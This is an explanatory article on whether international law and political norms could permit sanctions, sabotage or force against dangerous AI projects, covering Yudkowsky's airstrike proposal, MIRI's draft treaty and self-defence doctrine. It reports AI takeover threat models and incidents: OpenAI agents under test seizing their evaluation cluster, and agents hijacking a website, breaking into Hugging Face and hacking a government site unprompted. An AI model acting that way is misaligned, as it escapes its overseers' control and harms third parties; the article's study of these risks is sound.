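# International Norms on Coercive Action Against Dangerous AI Development

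## The measures, the proposals and the legal terms

A government may conclude that an artificial intelligence project in another country endangers everyone, including its own citizens. International norms on coercive action against dangerous AI development would set out in advance whether and when it may act against that project without the other country's consent. For now, states have only general international law, which they developed with armies and embassies in mind, and a few proposals that researchers and strategists have published since 2023. Some of those proposals go as far as air strikes on data centres.

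A coercive measure is an act, such as sanctions or bombing, by which a state pressures another state or disables its activity without its consent. Dangerous AI development means AI work that other states regard as a grave cross-border threat, and each proposal draws that line differently. The usual worry is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who fear it think a ban would come too late if it applied only once superintelligence appeared, so they draw the line earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many.

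### Legal rules and political norms

A legal rule is binding, and a state that breaks it owes amends to the state it has injured. A political norm is a shared expectation without legal force. A state that breaks one loses other states' trust and may face retaliation, but no court can enforce the norm. Either kind can be permissive, meaning that states accept that a state may take a measure under stated conditions, or restrictive, meaning that a state may not take the measure or may take it only within limits. The taboo on using nuclear weapons first is a strong restrictive norm and is mostly political.

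Legal rules on force come mainly from treaties and custom. A treaty binds the states that consent to it. Customary international law is unwritten and arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires or permits it, a belief known as *opinio juris*. Very few rules are peremptory, which means that no treaty may depart from them and only a later rule of the same rank can change them. The standard example is the ban on aggression. If that ban covers a strike on a data centre, two great powers could not make such a strike on a third country lawful by signing a treaty with each other.

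The central treaty is the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) prohibits states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. An analysis from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes this as a comprehensive prohibition with only two express limitations. One is authorisation by the Security Council, a fifteen-state body in which China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto. The other is self-defence, which Article 51 ties to an armed attack, meaning a grave use of force. Lawyers disagree about whether an imminent attack is enough to justify self-defence.

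The strikes that the United States and Israel launched on Iran on February 28, 2026 show how the test works. International lawyers writing in Just Security found a clear violation of the Charter because the Council had not authorised the attack, Iran had attacked neither country, and they saw no evidence of an imminent threat. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* also treats the legal analysis as straightforward. The rule is fairly clear, at least to these lawyers, but two states with the power to disregard it did so, and both facts bear on what a rule about AI could achieve.

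### The ladder of measures

Most of the law on measures short of force is based on three concepts. Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as expelling diplomats, and a state needs no justification for it. Non-intervention is the rule against coercing another state in matters that it may decide freely. A countermeasure is an act short of force that would normally be unlawful, but that a state may take to make another state stop breaching a legal duty. All three concepts are older than modern AI, and applying them to an AI project takes inference.

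| Measure | Plain example | Likely legal category (general rules applied to AI by inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic protest | A foreign ministry summons the ambassador and demands a halt | Ordinary diplomacy; retorsion if the ministry also expels diplomats |
| Export control | A government refuses licences for the sale of advanced AI chips to the country | Retorsion, unless a trade agreement guarantees the sale |
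| Sanctions | A government freezes the developer's assets and denies its staff visas | Retorsion where no treaty stands in the way; otherwise a breach, excusable only as a countermeasure |
| Seizure of chips | A navy boards a foreign merchant ship and takes its cargo of chips | A breach of the flag state's rights unless that state consents or another legal ground exists; possibly a use of force |
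| Cyber sabotage | A state covertly disables another state's training run | Often a prohibited intervention, excusable only as a countermeasure; a use of force if the damage is like that of a physical attack |
| Military strike | Aircraft destroy a data centre | A use of force, unlawful without Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence |

A measure's legal status depends on where it happens as well as what it involves. Customs officers who impound smuggled chips in their own port are enforcing domestic law, and other states have little ground to object. Seizing the same chips from a foreign ship raises a different legal question.

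The milder measures are stronger than they look, because a few countries control the supply of advanced AI chips. Andrea Miotti, founder of the nonprofit ControlAI, points out in Persuasion that one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, mostly to American designs, on machines that a single Dutch company builds. Refusing to sell is lawful in most cases and could hurt the target badly. Miotti also reports that in 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves, barring foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic, which had to disable both.

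Iran's strikes on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain are a recent example of the top rung also being used, though they had little to do with fear of AI. A legal analysis in Just Security examines the strikes under the law of armed conflict, which governs how a state fights. It deliberately leaves aside whether Iran was entitled to use force at all, a separate test that an attack can pass or fail regardless of how it is carried out.

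Sabotage, which falls between a refusal to sell and an air strike, can be hard to justify as a countermeasure. A countermeasure must respond to a breach, so the state using it has to name the duty that the other state broke. If that other state has signed no AI treaty, it is not obvious what the duty would be. This is again an inference from the general rule, but it means that a project could terrify neighbouring states and still give them no legal grounds for a countermeasure.

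### Loss of control and a rival's dominance

People who propose coercion have different fears. Some fear that humans will lose control of AI altogether. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe this as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that do not match humanity's own. They regard it as the default result if anyone builds superintelligence soon, because nobody can set an AI system's goals by hand. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than from instructions that engineers write line by line.

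Experts disagree about the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. He gives this estimate in lectures that appear in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He points to an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. In his view it unfolded almost like a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over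 fully. The incident is evidence of how such systems behave, but his estimate is a well-informed personal judgment that nobody has a way of checking.

Other people fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other state. In this case, the danger comes from an AI that works exactly as its builders intend. Better safety research eases the fear of losing control of AI, but it does not reassure a government that fears domination by a rival with an obedient superintelligence.

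The two fears imply different targets. If the danger is loss of control, a state's own laboratory is as threatening as an ally's or an enemy's. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that an American-Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else reached the same point. They therefore insist on a halt that covers every country. If the danger is a rival's dominance, the target is the rival's leading project, and the state that acts against it will probably want to keep its own.

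The two fears also lead to different measures. A government that worries about losing control of AI can hope to persuade its rival, since the rival would die too. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that rogue nations would have much less reason to cheat if most of the world understood the danger. Persuasion is of little use against a rival that already understands what it stands to gain. A government facing such a rival can seek a bargain that binds both sides, or it can try to slow the rival down by means ranging from chip controls to sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt and high in a world where rivals hold one another back by threats of sabotage. They favour the halt, so their ratings deserve some caution, but a halt does seem less likely to lead to war.

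In practice, the motives would mix. A universal halt would address both the fear of misaligned AI and the fear of dominance, and Scher and colleagues note that people unconcerned about misalignment may still support one. A one-sided strike on a competitor would address only the fear of dominance, but the attacker would have a strong incentive to say it was saving humanity. Other states would consider whether the attacker had first stopped its own AI development.

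### Yudkowsky's article and the first exchange over it

The idea of enforcing an AI ban by military means reached a wide public in March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed it in TIME magazine. He was responding to an open letter that had asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He thought six months was far too short and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for the tracking of every GPU (the type of chip used to train AI models). If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips anyway, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange".

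Many readers took this as a call for violence, and some as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had not proposed first use of nuclear weapons. He meant that the allies should carry out a conventional strike even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, a distinction he developed in Yudkowsky (2026), *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that a good law backs its commands with force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", so that people know they won't be shot if they pay their taxes. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he says, the United States and China should tell it plainly that they will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless it shuts the site down. He wants this warning given early because, in his view, wars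 have started when one side failed to see what the other would fight over.

The legal reply in 2023 was that treaties bind only their members. Yudkowsky agreed that this is true of most international agreements, including the nuclear ones, and he called an alliance that announces strikes on outsiders "extraordinary". But he cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. One critic, who thought Israel had been right to attack, answered that the strike could not serve as a precedent because it was unlawful and no treaty had authorized it. Another observed that Israel, India and Pakistan had all stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons without suffering military action for it.

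The critics had the stronger legal argument. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a state could foresee the force and avoid it, which makes it morally and practically different from an ambush. It does not show that the force would be lawful against a country that never accepted the rule, since a state can also announce an illegal attack months ahead. Article 2(4) covers threats as well as attacks, so the announcement itself would be open to challenge if the strike had no legal basis, though this too applies a general rule to a case that has not arisen. One participant in the 2023 debate suggested that force against a violator could be legal if all the great powers backed the ban and the Security Council supervised its enforcement, which would require much more than an alliance of willing states.

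### The proposals that followed

Later proposals kept the moratorium and specified how it would work. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) adopted the ceiling on computing power, citing AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's warning that loss of control could come within a few years. A 2025 scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), addressed the fear of a rival's dominance. Under MAIM, rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

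MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025, and its *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of a possible prohibition. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips, caps training and restricts some research. The coalition would first use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against holdouts. It would hold in reserve the option of disrupting superintelligence projects, which the draft calls Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

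People who agree on the danger disagree about how coercive the measures should be. Miotti, like Yudkowsky, wants superintelligence prohibited worldwide, but the tools he lists for use against outsiders are export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, want the United States to have enforcement tools ready but, unlike Yudkowsky, would not advertise them. "Certain things don't have to be said," Jeremie Harris told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He considers a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and expects a deadly AI accident to lead the American and Chinese presidents to make a direct deal instead. He says the United States does not yet have the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped.

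## How a norm on coercion could come into being

Jeremie Harris expects a direct deal between the American and Chinese presidents. That deal would commit only their two governments, and it would give neither a right against a third country that had not agreed to it. A legal rule can bind countries that have not signed a treaty only if it comes from custom, and international lawyers have a fairly settled test for whether a customary rule exists. No court has applied that test to AI, so any claim about how it applies to AI is an inference.

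### Practice and belief

The usual guide to whether a customary rule exists is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted the text after considering comments from governments. Under its test, states must generally follow a practice and must accept it as law (*opinio juris*), and anyone who claims that a rule exists has to find separate evidence for each. Governments routinely roll out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, but none of them thinks the law requires it, so the practice is not a customary rule. A belief that no state acts on, which the Commission calls "mere aspiration", also fails the test.

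The practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent. The Commission sets no minimum number of states or years, and it accepts that less practice may be enough when occasions for it are rare. That would make it easier for a rule about AI to form, since few foreign projects are likely to frighten a government enough for it to act. Some time must still pass, because the Commission rejects "instant custom".

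The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, showed how demanding the test for custom is in its *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by equidistance, along a line whose points are equally far from the nearest coasts. A 1958 convention provided for this method but did not bind West Germany, so the two countries had to argue that custom required it. The Court required practice that was "both extensive and virtually uniform" and that showed a general recognition of a legal duty. It was not persuaded by some fifteen boundaries that states had drawn or planned by equidistance. More than half of the states concerned had joined the convention or soon did, so they were presumably just applying it. The others had plenty of practical reasons to use the method, and the Court found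 "not a shred of evidence" that they had felt obliged to.

Export controls on a feared AI project would raise the same difficulty. If twenty governments refused to sell it chips, their refusals would not show that they believed in a special right to coerce dangerous projects. A government is usually free to refuse such sales without any special right, and it may do so to protect its own industry or weaken a rival.

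Only states and a few international organisations that exercise powers on their members' behalf, such as the European Union, make customary international law. A developer that pauses a training run or a nonprofit that publishes a draft treaty does not contribute directly, but a government's response to either may count.

### Statements, silence and votes

Both statements and physical acts count as state practice. The International Law Commission lists military operations, seizures of property, laws, court decisions, diplomatic notes, and states' conduct concerning treaties and resolutions, and it ranks none of these above the others. Evidence of *opinio juris* overlaps with that list and includes public statements on a state's behalf, military manuals, published opinions of government lawyers, court decisions and treaty provisions. The clearest evidence is an express statement that the law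 permits, requires or forbids the act. A considered statement by a senior minister outweighs an impulsive remark, and conduct against a state's own interests is better evidence than conduct that serves them. If the United States halted its own largest training runs and gave a legal duty as its reason, that would carry more weight than an American demand that China halt.

Restrictive norms are harder to detect, because a state that obeys one does nothing. In 1969 the International Court of Justice adopted its predecessor's 1927 view that states create custom by refraining from an act only if they refrain because they are conscious of a duty. No government is known to have bombed a foreign AI project out of fear of superintelligence, but that is little evidence of a norm against it. Governments may have respected the general ban on force, they may have feared retaliation, or their ministers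 may never have considered the idea.

A state's silence can amount to acceptance if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The state must have known of the conduct and had the time and ability to respond. Circumstances usually call for a reaction when the conduct affects the state's rights or interests. If the press reported that one country had sabotaged another's training run, the victim would clearly have reason to protest, but it might stay quiet to hide the damage or prepare its revenge, rather than because it considered the sabotage lawful. Silence from a country with no AI industry is even weaker evidence of acceptance, since that country may have seen no reason to comment.

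A UN resolution cannot create custom by itself, though it can be evidence of what states believe the law to be. Resolutions of the General Assembly matter most, because nearly every state has a vote there. The International Court of Justice relied on them in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over its support for the contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan ports. The Court treated consent to a 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states as acceptance of the rules in it, including the ban on force. The United States had supported an earlier declaration against intervention while calling it "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". The Court noted that the United States had attached no such remark to the 1970 text.

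The same checks would apply to a future resolution on AI. A text that condemned uncontrolled superintelligence without mentioning international law would not be evidence for or against a right to sabotage. If several states voted against the text or abstained, it would probably not reflect custom.

Treaties can also contribute to customary law. When members follow a treaty among themselves, they are probably just carrying out its terms, so the International Law Commission gives more weight to how they treat outsiders and how outsiders treat one another. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, the coalition's conduct towards outsiders would include sanctions on holdouts, with Protective Actions kept in reserve. The treaty could generate a general rule if the holdouts came to accept that the law entitled the coalition to act. If they shut their data centres because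 they expected to be bombed, they would be yielding to pressure, without the *opinio juris* that a customary rule requires.

### Objecting from the start

A state can exempt itself from a customary rule by objecting while the rule is still forming. Under the Commission's strict conditions, such a persistent objector must object clearly, make its objection known to other states and repeat it when circumstances call for that. A new objection is too late once the rule has formed, and a state that drops its objection becomes bound by the rule. A state can object in words alone, so objecting takes little effort.

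Objections would be a serious problem for a norm permitting coercion against AI development, because the states most likely to object would be those that expected to be targets, and other states could not rely on the new rule against them. If enough states objected, the rule would not form. A state that wanted to keep the option of sabotaging AI projects could likewise object to an emerging ban on such sabotage. It would then be free of that ban, but still bound by the older rules on force and non-intervention.

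### Which states are specially affected

The 1969 judgment gave extra importance to states "whose interests are specially affected" by requiring that their practice be part of the pattern. The Court contrasted them with landlocked countries, which had no particular reason to join a convention on the seabed. The International Law Commission describes specially affected states as those most involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule, and adds that the term does not refer to how powerful a state is.

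One answer for AI is that these are the few states with frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China. Other governments would want to stop projects on these states' territory, and these states know most about what such projects involve. On this view, either country could prevent a rule from forming by staying out of the practice, but the two together could not create one. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a view shared by the two parties to the case was not enough and that it also had to look for general practice.

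The other answer is every state exposed to the risk. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, no country has as little at stake as a landlocked state has in seabed law. The category then makes very little difference, because the Commission's ordinary standard of widespread and representative practice applies to all states alike. A protest from Kenya or Brazil would count towards the pattern just as an American justification would. A permissive rule would need the support of many governments that could never use it, and would probably form slowly, if at all.

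The broad answer fits the Commission's text better. The Commission's examples include both sides of a relationship, such as coastal states and the states whose flags ships fly, or countries that export capital and countries that receive it. For a rule on coercion, the matching pair would be the states able to coerce and the states they might coerce. The second group includes any country that hosts large data centres or hopes to. The narrow answer also comes uncomfortably close to a test of power. In 1949 the Court rejected a claimed right to intervene abroad to collect evidence, partly because it "would be reserved for the most powerful States".

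The great powers could still block a rule, because on either answer a practice concerning advanced AI could hardly be representative without American and Chinese participation. The two countries might also develop a customary rule about how far each may interfere with the other's projects, which would bind only them. The Commission calls rules that bind only a limited number of states particular customary law.

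### Breaches, excuses and claims of right

States break rules fairly often, and the effect on the rule depends largely on how they defend themselves. In 1986 the International Court of Justice said that it did not expect perfect compliance. A state that breaks a rule but appeals to an exception within it confirms the rule, even if the defence is a bad one. If a state instead relies on "a novel right or an unprecedented exception", and other states share its view in principle, the law may begin to change.

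The United States had publicly explained some of its interventions by pointing to another country's ideology, armaments or foreign policy. The Court treated these explanations as statements of policy, because American officials had not claimed a legal right to intervene on such grounds. Their only legal justification was collective self-defence, a long-established exception. The Court therefore found no new right to support an opposition movement in another country, no matter how many states had done so.

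Suppose a government bombs a foreign data centre. If it denies responsibility, it claims no right to act. If it says it was defending itself against an imminent attack, it appeals to a version of an existing exception to the ban on force and leaves the ban in place. If it says every state may destroy an AI project that threatens humanity, it claims a new right, and whether that claim gains acceptance depends on how other states respond. This is why other states' reactions to Israel's raid on Osirak, the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian centrifuges and the 2026 strikes on Iran matter at least as much as the acts themselves. The rules could also change more slowly, if states keep broadening the idea of self-defence and others keep accepting the broader version.

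A state's claim to a new right can gain acceptance quickly. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the seabed off the American coast. The International Court of Justice traced the doctrine of the continental shelf to that proclamation, and by 1958 states had written the doctrine into a convention. But every coastal state could copy Truman's claim and benefit. Most states would gain much less from a right to disable foreign AI projects, since they lack the means to use it and might one day be its target. The precedent is more encouraging for a right to impose sanctions, which many more governments could use.

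Covert sabotage does little to create customary law. According to the International Law Commission, state practice counts only if other states know of it, although it need not be public. A secret operation therefore contributes nothing until other states discover it. Even then, a government that denies its part has asserted no right for others to accept or reject. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, two rivals might each expect the other to sabotage a bid for dominance, and plan around it, without either thinking the sabotage lawful.

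The same point distinguishes two of the proposals for enforcing a halt. Jeremie Harris's unadvertised tools may be sensible diplomacy, but they would not help build a legal rule. Yudkowsky's open warning to North Korea could do more, provided that the United States and China also claimed a legal right to strike, because other states could then respond to that claim.

### The ban on aggression

States can change ordinary custom by adopting a new practice and coming to accept it as law, but a peremptory norm is harder to change. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a rule is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it as such, and only another peremptory norm can replace it.

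In 1966 the International Law Commission called the Charter's law on the use of force "a conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule. The International Court of Justice quoted that view in the Nicaragua case as further evidence that the ban on force was custom, but did not need to decide whether the ban was peremptory. Lawyers still disagree about whether every unlawful use of force breaches a peremptory norm. The Commission's 2022 list of such norms includes the ban on aggression, which is narrower than the ban on force. A brief naval boarding to seize chips might not amount to aggression. That argument would be harder to make for bombing a data centre, because the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombardment of another state's territory, if it is grave enough.

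A norm permitting force would therefore require practically the whole community of states to accept a new rule of the same rank as the existing one. A run of successful strikes, even with the approval of the attackers' allies, would fall far short of that. Until states accepted the new rule, each strike meant to help establish it would violate the existing one, and a government's lawyers would have to advise that the strike was unlawful. A state's past objections to the existing rule might not exempt it either, since the Commission expressly leaves open whether a persistent objector can escape a peremptory norm.

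Governments that want to use force are more likely to claim self-defence or ask the Security Council for authorisation than to try to replace the ban on force, because the law already contains both exceptions. A norm restricting force faces no comparable obstacle, since it would add detail to the ban rather than replace it. States could, for example, agree by treaty at any time never to attack one another's AI laboratories.

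### How political norms spread

Political norms can form without states believing they are legally bound. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account, which has three stages. In the first, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new standard. In the second, called a cascade, other states imitate the early adopters because they feel pressure to conform, want legitimacy abroad or have leaders who care about their standing. In the third, the norm becomes so familiar that hardly anyone debates it. Many norms never get past the first stage.

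Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage, a norm whose emergence they date from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848. By 1930 only twenty countries had adopted it. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, some without any domestic pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to give women the vote, ten to twenty years before Britain and the United States, so small countries can evidently start a norm. An individual can also start one. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then helped to found what became the Red Cross, which promoted the treaty protecting the wounded and medical staff.

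Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point between the first two stages at roughly a third of all states, or about 64 of the 193 UN members, and say that cascades seldom start with fewer. They also think it matters which states join, because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain critical states. A country that makes land mines, for example, is critical to a ban on them, while a country without any is not.

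Norm-building on AI is still at the first stage. Yudkowsky and his colleagues look like norm entrepreneurs, and their institute gives them the organisational platform that Finnemore and Sikkink consider necessary. Their case is difficult because a new norm has to compete with existing ones. Dunant had to persuade generals that they could spare the wounded and still win wars. Advocates of coercion have to persuade governments that bombing or sabotage is compatible with sovereignty, which most governments value highly.

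The figure of a third transfers poorly to this subject. Women's suffrage took effect in each country that adopted it, whatever its neighbours did. But sixty-four countries without advanced chips could endorse a halt to superintelligence without slowing the leading projects. The critical states for a halt are the United States and China, together with the places that control the supply of chips, above all Taiwan and the Netherlands. The critical states for a norm permitting sabotage or force are those able to carry it out. Support from other countries would still affect whether people saw the act as enforcement or as aggression.

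The small number of capable states could also make a norm easier to establish. Two governments can reach an understanding about limits on sabotage without waiting for dozens of others, and each has a strong interest in knowing what the other will tolerate. But if one of them breaks the understanding, there is no wider group of states to sustain it.

A norm may also take too long to form. Suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point, whereas the AI proposals date from 2023 and their supporters think the danger could arrive within years. States can move much faster when they want the same thing, as they did on the continental shelf. A deadly AI accident might lead them to do so again, as Harris expects, but it might just as easily start a quarrel over who was to blame.

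A political norm can exist even when an important state does not follow it. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt it had to explain why it kept using land mines in South Korea. It would not have needed to do so without an emerging norm against mines. A norm on AI could show the same sign before any treaty exists, if governments began to justify training runs that they had previously just announced.

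### What would have to be observed

Anyone who claims that a norm on coercion against AI projects exists should be able to point to the items below. The first seven concern a legal rule, and the last two concern a political norm.

1. A state has used a coercive measure against a foreign AI project, or has deliberately refrained from one, and other states know about it.
2. The state has given a legal reason. For a new permissive rule, it has claimed a right to act against dangerous AI and has not relied only on an old exception such as self-defence.
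3. States outside its alliance have accepted that reason. Where they stayed silent, they knew of the act, had time to respond and had cause to.
4. The practice includes the United States and China, and also countries that could become targets.
5. Governments treat similar cases alike, including cases in which the dangerous project belongs to an ally or to a great power.
6. Few states have objected while the rule was forming. Supporters of any UN resolution on the subject described it as law when they voted, and hardly anyone voted against it or abstained.
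7. If the measure amounts to aggression, the community of states as a whole has accepted a new rule of peremptory rank that allows it.
8. The states whose cooperation the norm needs follow it even when breaking it would be useful to them.
9. Governments that depart from the norm feel obliged to explain themselves, and other governments criticise them for it.

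## Force in self-defence against an AI project

A government that bombed a foreign AI project without the Security Council's approval would probably call the strike self-defence, because that is the only exception to the ban on force that a state can use on its own judgement. A hypothetical case helps show what the government would have to prove. A state learns from its spies that a rival will finish training a new AI system within weeks. The state's own scientists believe that the system could escape human control and that nobody could then recall it. The rival's scientists disagree, and the rival refuses to stop. Any conclusion about this case has to be inferred from general rules.

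### Articles 2(4) and 51

In the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a 2024 series from the Lieber Institute at West Point, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen treat consent as a third exception to the ban on force in Article 2(4), alongside the Charter's own two. A government that lost control of a laboratory on its own soil could invite another state to destroy it. The rival in the hypothetical case does not consent, so the worried state has to rely on self-defence.

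Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member. A state that uses the right must report to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. Customary law also requires the force to be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work, and proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than defence requires.

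In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest forms of force are armed attacks, and it judged gravity by an operation's scale and effects. Sending armed bands into another country can qualify if the bands do what an invading army would do. A frontier incident does not qualify, and neither does giving rebels weapons or money. On the Court's view, a state can therefore suffer unlawful force without gaining the right to use force in self-defence. The United States has long rejected this view and claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful force.

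### The Caroline formula

The words "if an armed attack occurs" seem to require a state to wait until it is attacked. Lawyers who disagree usually begin with the *Caroline* incident of 1837, in which British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned an American steamer that had been supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

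The formula is an awkward foundation for modern law. Webster wrote it when states could still lawfully go to war, and the *Caroline* was already helping an armed campaign when the British burned it. The formula remains in use mainly because no later wording is as widely accepted.

Governments and lawyers disagree about how early a state may use force in self-defence. Strict readers of Article 51 of the UN Charter hold that an attack must have begun. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, has repeatedly opposed any reinterpretation of the article. Supporters of anticipatory self-defence would let a state strike first if an attack is about to begin. Isabelle Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023), calls this right widely recognised, and a panel of senior figures that advised the UN Secretary-General in 2004 also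 accepted it. The International Court of Justice expressed no view on it in a 1986 case because neither party had raised the point.

Preventive force has far fewer defenders. The United States came close to claiming a right to it in its National Security Strategy of 2002, which argued that terrorists and weapons of mass destruction had made it too dangerous to wait for visible preparations for an attack. The UN panel replied that a state with good evidence of a distant threat should take it to the Security Council, because allowing one state to act alone would allow every state to do so. In 2005 the International Court of Justice said in a case between Congo and Uganda that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect wider security interests.

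A few scholars would go further than the courts. In *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard propose that a state could lawfully act against a "non-imminent and latent threat" of grave force, a conclusion they call controversial. Their argument rests on AI as a means of defence, so it does not directly support an attack on someone else's AI. But a state that used force against an AI project it feared would have to ask a court to accept a similar claim, that force can be lawful before a threat is imminent.

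### Whether training is an armed attack

When a rival state trains a model, the computation takes place inside its own borders and causes no injury or damage abroad. Russell Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that an act counts as force because of its effects on people, property or infrastructure. In his view, even sending an AI-enabled military system into another state's territory is not a use of force until it causes harm, although it may be an unlawful threat. If so, computation inside a state's own borders can hardly be a use of force.

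Building a weapon isn't an attack either. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found no rule limiting a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. A missile stockpile may alarm a neighbour, but it doesn't by itself give the neighbour a right to use force, and the same should be true of a powerful AI system.

Corn and Jensen reach much the same result through different reasoning. In their Lieber Institute article, they ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They first examine China's own conduct and find it "extremely unlikely" that Chinese AI development would amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defence as a response. But they were writing about competition for technological advantage and did not consider a system that its own builders could not control.

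The worried state would therefore have to base its case on what the system might do after it escaped, rather than on the training run. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), a post by the lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem, lists several incidents of harm by AI agents. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and used it as a bulletin board for AI agents. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a developer of computing tools. Late in September, the press reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions. Nothing in the post suggests harm on the scale of an armed attack, but the incidents support part of the worried state's case, since AI systems have now crossed borders and done damage that nobody ordered.

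### Harm that nobody intends

If the system did escape and kill people abroad, its makers would not have wanted that. Buchan reports that most writers think a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it uses force intentionally. He separates three versions of the requirement:

- **Specific intent:** the state must mean to hit the particular target that it hits.
- **Hostile intent:** it must mean to use force against the state that suffers the harm, although it may hit the wrong building there.
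- **General intent:** it must mean to use force against somebody, even if the harm falls on a third country.

The few writers who address the question mostly favour hostile intent. An AI project that escaped its developers' control would meet none of the three criteria.

Buchan disagrees with these writers and thinks that a state can breach the ban without intent or even negligence. One of his examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when the pilots had an outdated map. China told the Security Council that the bombing broke international law "whether deliberate or not", but it did not mention Article 2(4), so the case is weaker evidence than he suggests. He also relies on recent official statements about cyber operations. None of them makes intention a condition, and Australia and New Zealand count effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected".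 These statements are better evidence, but most of the governments have not addressed whether intention is required, and that omission shows little about what they believe the law to be.

Buchan would replace intention with a test of whether the state caused the harm. The first step is to establish whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct. The second step limits which of the resulting harms the state is responsible for. International courts have asked whether harm was direct, proximate or foreseeable, and he prefers foreseeability, judged by what a reasonable state would have expected. Under this test, a state is responsible if it flies a surveillance drone into a forecast storm and the drone crashes on a village across the border, but not if freak weather brings the drone down.

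Buchan's closest example to an escaping AI is a cyber weapon that a state plants inside a foreign nuclear plant's isolated network. A technician accidentally lets it out, and it does damage in other countries. Buchan holds the state responsible even if it took reasonable steps to contain the weapon, because escape was foreseeable. He also imagines software that is instructed to copy data but autonomously deletes it or shuts down networks instead. He thought current technology had not reached that stage, although the incidents later in 2026 suggest that it was closer than he believed. He argues that a state should not deploy a system unless it is reasonably confident of how the system will behave.

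Under this test, the rival in the hypothetical case would struggle to claim that it did not foresee the danger. Researchers have warned about loss of control for years, and the worried state's warning would make the danger harder to deny. A formal, detailed protest could therefore support a later claim for compensation, even if the rival ignored it.

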